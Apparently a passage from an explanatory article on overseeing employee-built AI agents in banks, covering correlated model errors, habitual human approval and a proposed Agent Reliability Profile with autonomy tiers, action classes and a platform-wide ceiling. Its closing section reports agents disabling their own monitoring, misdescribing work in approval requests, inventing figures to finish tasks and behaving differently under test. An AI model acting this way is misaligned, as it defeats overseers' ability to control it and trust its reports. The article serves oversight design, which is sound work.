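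N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Here N is the number of agents and ρ is the correlation. Ten agents on the same model are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones, and ten on different models to about 2.2. Adding more agents on the same model hardly helps, because the equivalent number cannot exceed 1/ρ, or about 1.5. A bank that has a second agent on the same model check the first gets much less protection than it may expect.

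The formula should not be applied directly to a bank's 20,000 agents, because they do different jobs. One employee's agent reads loan agreements and another's summarises meetings, whereas the small models that Begin and colleagues used all answered the same questions. Different instructions may also lower the correlation between agents. When the researchers gave ten agents different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, the correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.44.

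Using several suppliers may only slightly reduce the risk of shared errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Those figures probably exaggerate the models' shared faults, because an unlikely event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) chose groups of five models that produce their answers in dissimilar ways and let each group vote. These groups gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups. The study did not cover agents that use tools.

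Ordinary software is a more independent check. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) describes a system in which 21 agents each construct an investment portfolio. It warns that if all of them use the same language model, apparent diversification could be "a single hidden bet". It recommends using several models and adding conventional optimisation programs. The credit analyst could similarly check the debt ratio by recalculating it in a spreadsheet.

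More capable models may not solve this. Begin and colleagues cite *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which covered more than 350 models, as evidence that models' errors become more correlated as capability increases. If so, better agents would fail less often, but more of them would fail on the same cases.

One clear advantage of shared parts is that a bank can repair them once for everyone. Correcting the access template could fix thousands of agents in an afternoon, while 20,000 separate scripts on laptops would each need their own repair.

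### Approval that turns into habit

People have less reason to check a more reliable agent, so better models could make human approval a weaker safeguard just as banks begin to rely on it for more important actions.

Agents may also seem dependable before they are. Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation* found that over 24 months of model development, accuracy climbed steadily but reliability, which includes giving consistent results when an agent repeats a task, improved only slightly. On open-ended tasks, reliability barely improved. An analyst who sees her agent succeed more often each month could easily stop checking it too soon.

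The main objection is that approving requests out of habit may not be inevitable, especially among professionals who receive few of them. That is a reason to measure how carefully people approve actions, which is one of the more original parts of the Agent Reliability Profile.

### Whether these agents do enough to matter

Many employee-built agents may only read documents and draft text. Alexander and Xiao (2026), in *An agentic bank?*, advise readers to treat banks' claims about AI adoption skeptically because there is no clear definition to check them against. Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, expects most agents in finance to work under supervision and within narrow limits in the near term. If so, most builders have no actions to approve, and an update is more likely to cause errors in a draft than in a bank's records.

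This is a good objection to alarm about the present, but it is less reassuring about later years, because the same agents can gain new powers without anyone rebuilding them. The analyst only has to add a connection and change a setting to turn her drafting agent into one that updates records. No bank has published the share of its agents that can change records, so outsiders cannot tell how quickly this is happening.

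The argument is only partly about employees, because model updates, shared faults and careless approval also affect agents built by engineers. Employees add a much larger number of agents, many made by people who have never written a software test. A bank that replaced 20,000 small agents with 50 central ones would have fewer to review, but each would serve far more people, so a fault in one could do more damage. The argument therefore supports tight control of the platform more than it supports taking the tools away from staff.

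### How an Agent Reliability Profile works

Hsu and colleagues published their proposal as a working draft in September 2026. Mike Hsu, the first author, is a former acting head of the OCC. He now works at MLCommons, a non-profit that develops AI benchmarks and sponsors the proposal.

A profile covers one agent as a particular bank runs it, and contains a claim that tests can disprove. The claim applies only within a scope, which the paper defines as S = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C). T is the agent's autonomy tier, O is its domain of use, A⁺ and A⁻ are the actions it may and may not take, and C is the set of controls around it.

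An autonomy tier grades how much an agent does without a person, and who or what takes over when it cannot continue. There are five tiers, plus a label for agents that nobody has properly described. The last column applies the tiers to the credit analyst's agent.

| Tier | What the agent does | Who or what takes over | The analyst's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | Reads or suggests, but takes no action | Nobody needs to, since a person does the work | Finds a debt limit |
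| T1 | Helps with single actions, each at a person's request | The person | Drafts one email, which she edits and sends |
| T2 | Does a task of several steps, but a person approves every material action | The person | Proposes ratios, which she checks before they enter the system |
| T3 | Does the whole task and asks for help if it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard | The person, when asked | Enters most ratios itself and refers unusual ones to her |
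| T4 | Acts within fixed limits without approval at the time | The system, by moving to a tested safe state | Enters ratios at 7 a.m., with software that blocks anything else |
| U | Unknown, because its limits, actions or fallback are unspecified | Undefined | Runs at 7 a.m. as she first set it up |

The scheduled agent that the analyst built in an afternoon would be rated U rather than T4 because she never defined or tested what happens when it fails. The proposal would require a bank to fix such an agent, suspend it or formally accept a high risk. But a higher tier is not always more dangerous. The paper argues that a T4 agent with a tested safe state may be safer than a T3 agent that depends on a distracted person.

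The domain of use is the setting in which the bank has assessed the agent, including its data, customers and country. The idea comes from automated driving, where a car may be safe on a motorway but not in a snowstorm. The paper lists 52 possible uses in finance, including covenant monitoring. An agent should recognise when a request falls outside its domain and stop.

Actions fall into twelve classes, ordered mainly by how hard they are to undo. The examples here are from a lending department.

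| Class | Example | How hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| A1 Read | Open a loan agreement | Nothing to undo |
| A2 Analyse | Calculate a debt ratio | Nothing to undo |
| A3 Draft | Write an email for the analyst to send | Fully reversible |
| A4 Recommend | Suggest that a colleague look at a borrower | Fully reversible |
| A5 Write internally | Enter a ratio | Reversible |
| A6 Commit internally | Close the quarter's covenant check | Partly reversible |
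| A7 Communicate externally | Email a borrower | Hard to reverse |
| A8 Make a limited transaction | Put a hold on a credit line | Partly reversible |
| A9 Move funds | Pay out a loan | Irreversible |
| A10 File with a regulator | Submit a return | Irreversible, with legal effect |
| A11 Change access or infrastructure | Open a restricted folder to other users | Irreversible, and increases other risks |
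| A12 Delegate | Create another agent | Increases other risks |

A weakness of the order is that reading counts as having nothing to undo, because the scale leaves out data leaks. A bank cannot retrieve a Social Security number once it has leaked. The profile partly makes up for this by recording how sensitive the agent's data are.

The fourth part, the control envelope, covers all the controls on the agent. The paper lists 55 of them in six layers. Controls on the model include refusing requests outside its job. Controls on tools include giving the agent a narrow login, and those on the surrounding software include logs and approval steps. The environment layer includes the ability to reverse a change. The last two layers cover links between agents and the management of a whole platform. The bank chooses its own controls, and the profile tests whether they are actually in place. If a policy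 allows an agent only to read but its login also lets it write, the profile has to record the conflict.

A profile's evidence is graded at three levels. At Level 1, the bank compiles the profile from documents and settings without running the agent. At Level 2, the bank tests the agent, and at Level 3, an independent assessor runs the tests. The overall level is the lowest among the profile's four parts, so excellent evidence about an agent's controls does not raise it if the agent's autonomy is only a guess. Some conditions are pass or fail, and a good average cannot make up for failing one.

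### A profile for the credit analyst's agent

Here is a short profile for the version that updates the loan-monitoring system.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | The credit analyst |
| Tier | T2. She approves each entry after seeing the old ratio, the new one and the relevant line of the accounts |
| Domain | Quarterly covenant checks on her team's loans to companies |
| Permitted actions | A1, A2, A3, and A5 for the debt-ratio field only |
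| Prohibited actions | All of A6 to A12, and any change to a debt limit |
| Controls | Its own login, access to her team's borrowers only, approval of each entry, a full log, and a way to restore old values |
| Pass-or-fail conditions | No attempt to change a limit, no invented figures, and it stops if someone gives it a property company's accounts |
| Not covered | Loans to individuals or property companies, and running on a schedule |
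| Evidence | Level 1. Nobody has tested it independently |
| Valid for | One month, or until the model, tools, data or controls change |

Filling this in would require a few useful decisions. For example, the version of the agent described earlier also records whether a borrower kept its promise, and that might count as A6 rather than A5 because colleagues would treat the check as finished. According to the paper, borderline actions will probably take up committees' time.

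The one-month limit comes from the paper's examples. If each monthly renewal took the owner ten minutes, renewing 20,000 agents would take 40,000 hours a year, the same as a two-hour annual review of each. The work would fall on the builders rather than on a central team, which makes it easier to staff but more likely to become a formality.

### Why careless approval moves an agent from T2 to T3

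For the analyst's agent to reach T2, Hsu and colleagues require evidence from the approval log that she takes time over decisions and sometimes edits or rejects a proposal. An approval box on her screen is not enough. If she accepts 200 entries in five minutes, she spends a second and a half on each. In practice the agent is then completing the whole task itself, so it belongs in T3, whatever its settings are.

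After this change, the bank can no longer count her approval as protection against every error. It has to either show that the agent asks for help at the right moments and that she can take over quickly when it does, or get her to engage again, for example by requiring a full review whenever a defined warning sign appears.

A low rejection rate in the logs is weak evidence of how well a reviewer catches errors. If the agent is right 99% of the time, even a perfect reviewer will reject only about two of 200 entries. The paper therefore suggests planting harmless but wrong proposals, which software intercepts before they take effect, and counting how many the reviewer catches.

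Measuring a reviewer's catch rate precisely takes many such tests. If the analyst catches ten of 20 planted errors, her true catch rate could be from about 27% to 73%. Planting all 20 in one week would raise the share of wrong entries from 1% to about 10%, and she would probably notice and become more careful. A bank could spread the tests over several months or pool the results for a team. The paper also recommends safeguards to keep managers from using the results to punish people. This is sensible because reviewers who fear punishment may reject more correct entries.

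### One ceiling for every agent on a platform

Writing even short profiles for 20,000 agents that builders keep changing would be a lot of work. Hsu and colleagues therefore propose a separate Platform Baseline Profile, which states the limits on what any agent on the platform can do. A bank might declare, for instance, that no employee-built agent can send external messages, move money or reach data outside its user's access rights. Software, not just a written policy, must prevent these actions.

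The platform needs six properties:

- software that enforces a maximum autonomy tier
- a closed list of approved tools, with a record of each version
- a permanent record of what each session could access
- technical separation of different users' data
- version control over the platform's parts
- a map of which agents depend on which part

Each agent's profile then inherits the platform's limits, and the platform can fill in most of a Level 1 profile automatically. An independent assessor would examine the platform once, and the bank would test individual agents only where the risk justified it. This answers much of the argument about review, because the bank's assurance no longer depends on 20,000 builders choosing the right settings.

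One strength of the claim that the ceiling holds is that a single forbidden email from any agent on the platform would disprove it. But the claim covers only containment, so the ceiling, like Singapore's proposed checkpoint, would not catch a ratio that is wrong but plausible.

A limit on agents' actions is also easier to enforce than a limit on their autonomy. Software can remove the "Never ask" option that some products offer, so that an approval request always appears, but it cannot make anyone read the request. Because the difference between T2 and T3 depends on how people behave, a firm that says its platform allows at most T2 still has to monitor its reviewers.

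Updates could also cause trouble, because a material change to the platform invalidates its profile and every agent's profile. If each new model counted as such a change, a bank might have 20,000 invalid profiles several times a year. The map of dependencies should help, and limits enforced through logins should still work with a new model. The bank would still need to retest any control that relies on the model to refuse a request.

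### What the authors concede

Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that a profile describes an agent at one moment, and that tests leave out some of the complexity of real work. Banks also produce the evidence for Levels 1 and 2 themselves and have an incentive to classify their agents favourably. The profile does not cover fairness, legal compliance or cybersecurity. Firms with many old systems may be unable to list every tool an agent can reach.

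The proposal's most serious concession is that a defective ceiling in the platform would undermine every profile that relies on it. How to attack-test a platform with thousands of agents is still an open problem. In effect, the proposal replaces many small, poorly checked claims with one large claim that has to be right. That seems a good trade because a bank can test one claim thoroughly, but a mistake in it would do correspondingly more damage.

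Much of the scheme remains untested. Nobody knows whether two reviewers would put the same agent in the same tier, which patterns in an approval log indicate careful review, or whether planted errors predict how people respond to real ones. Most importantly, nobody has shown that agents with good profiles cause fewer incidents. The plan is to investigate these questions in five phases and to stop at some points if the profiles prove too expensive or don't help anyone make decisions.

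### Registering, restricting or limiting agents instead

Banks have simpler options, each of which deals with part of the problem.

| Approach | Burden of review | Model updates and shared faults | Habitual approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register every agent | Unchanged, but the bank knows what exists | Shows which agents to retest, if entries list their parts | No effect |
| Restrict who may build | Falls with the number of agents | Little effect | No effect |
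| Allow only reading and drafting | Much lighter | Errors reach a person before they reach a record | Replaced by the habit of trusting drafts |
| Enforce a platform ceiling, with profiles | One thorough review and many light ones | Limits the damage, but a faulty ceiling affects everyone | Measured, if the bank plants errors |

Almost every other oversight measure depends on a register of agents, but a register doesn't control the agents by itself. Bandara and colleagues want software to keep checking how systems are configured, because one day's evidence is of little use the next. An automatic register on the bank's own platform would cost little, but it would still miss shadow agents.

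The most direct way to reduce the number of agents is to restrict who may build them. If a bank cut its builders from 20,000 to 2,000 and each had one agent, spending two hours reviewing each agent would take 4,000 hours in total instead of 40,000. Goldman Sachs has taken a similar approach with coding tools. But the people closest to the work lose a tool they find useful, and some may turn to unapproved ones.

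Limiting agents to reading and drafting would immediately remove the most dangerous actions, and it requires no new theory of autonomy. But staff would have to make every change themselves. At a minute per entry, the analyst would spend 40 minutes a day copying ratios into the loan-monitoring system. She might also copy them without checking them. The agent's errors would then still enter the system, but under her name and with less evidence that an agent produced them.

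A bank could combine these options by limiting every employee-built agent to reading and drafting by default, having the platform keep the register, and requiring a tested profile before it lets any agent change records. Only the last step takes much human work, and it applies to the agents that are worth the effort.

### Agents that overstep their instructions

These measures all assume that the most likely mistake is a human one, such as granting too much access or skipping a test. In October 2026, OpenAI described agents that had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the monitoring of their work, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Some controls designed to catch builders' carelessness may not suit agents that act this way.

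The weakest controls are those that need the agent's cooperation. At T3, a person steps in when the agent asks for help, but an agent that wrongly treats an action as permitted has no reason to ask. The same problem affects written prohibitions and the requirement that an agent recognise when a task is outside its domain. Approval can also fail if the agent misdescribes its work in the request.

Controls that withhold access work in both cases. If the analyst's agent has a login that cannot edit debt limits, it doesn't matter whether the danger comes from something she overlooked or from how the agent reads her instructions. Logs also help in both cases if the agent cannot reach the system that stores them. Most employee-built agents probably work nowhere near a monitoring system, unlike agents that write code. A bank can keep it that way by prohibiting A11 and A12 on the whole platform,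 and it would lose little by doing so, since covenant monitoring needs neither.

Withholding access cannot stop an agent from misusing the access it needs for its work. An agent allowed to edit debt ratios could invent plausible figures just to finish its task, and Galletti warns that such problems can compound while an agent keeps acting in a bank's systems. Testing before launch might not reveal this, because some agents may recognise a test and behave differently. Hsu and colleagues leave that problem open. The bank would have to keep checking a random sample of entries against the borrowers' own accounts, using a person or program that does not rely on the agent's report.
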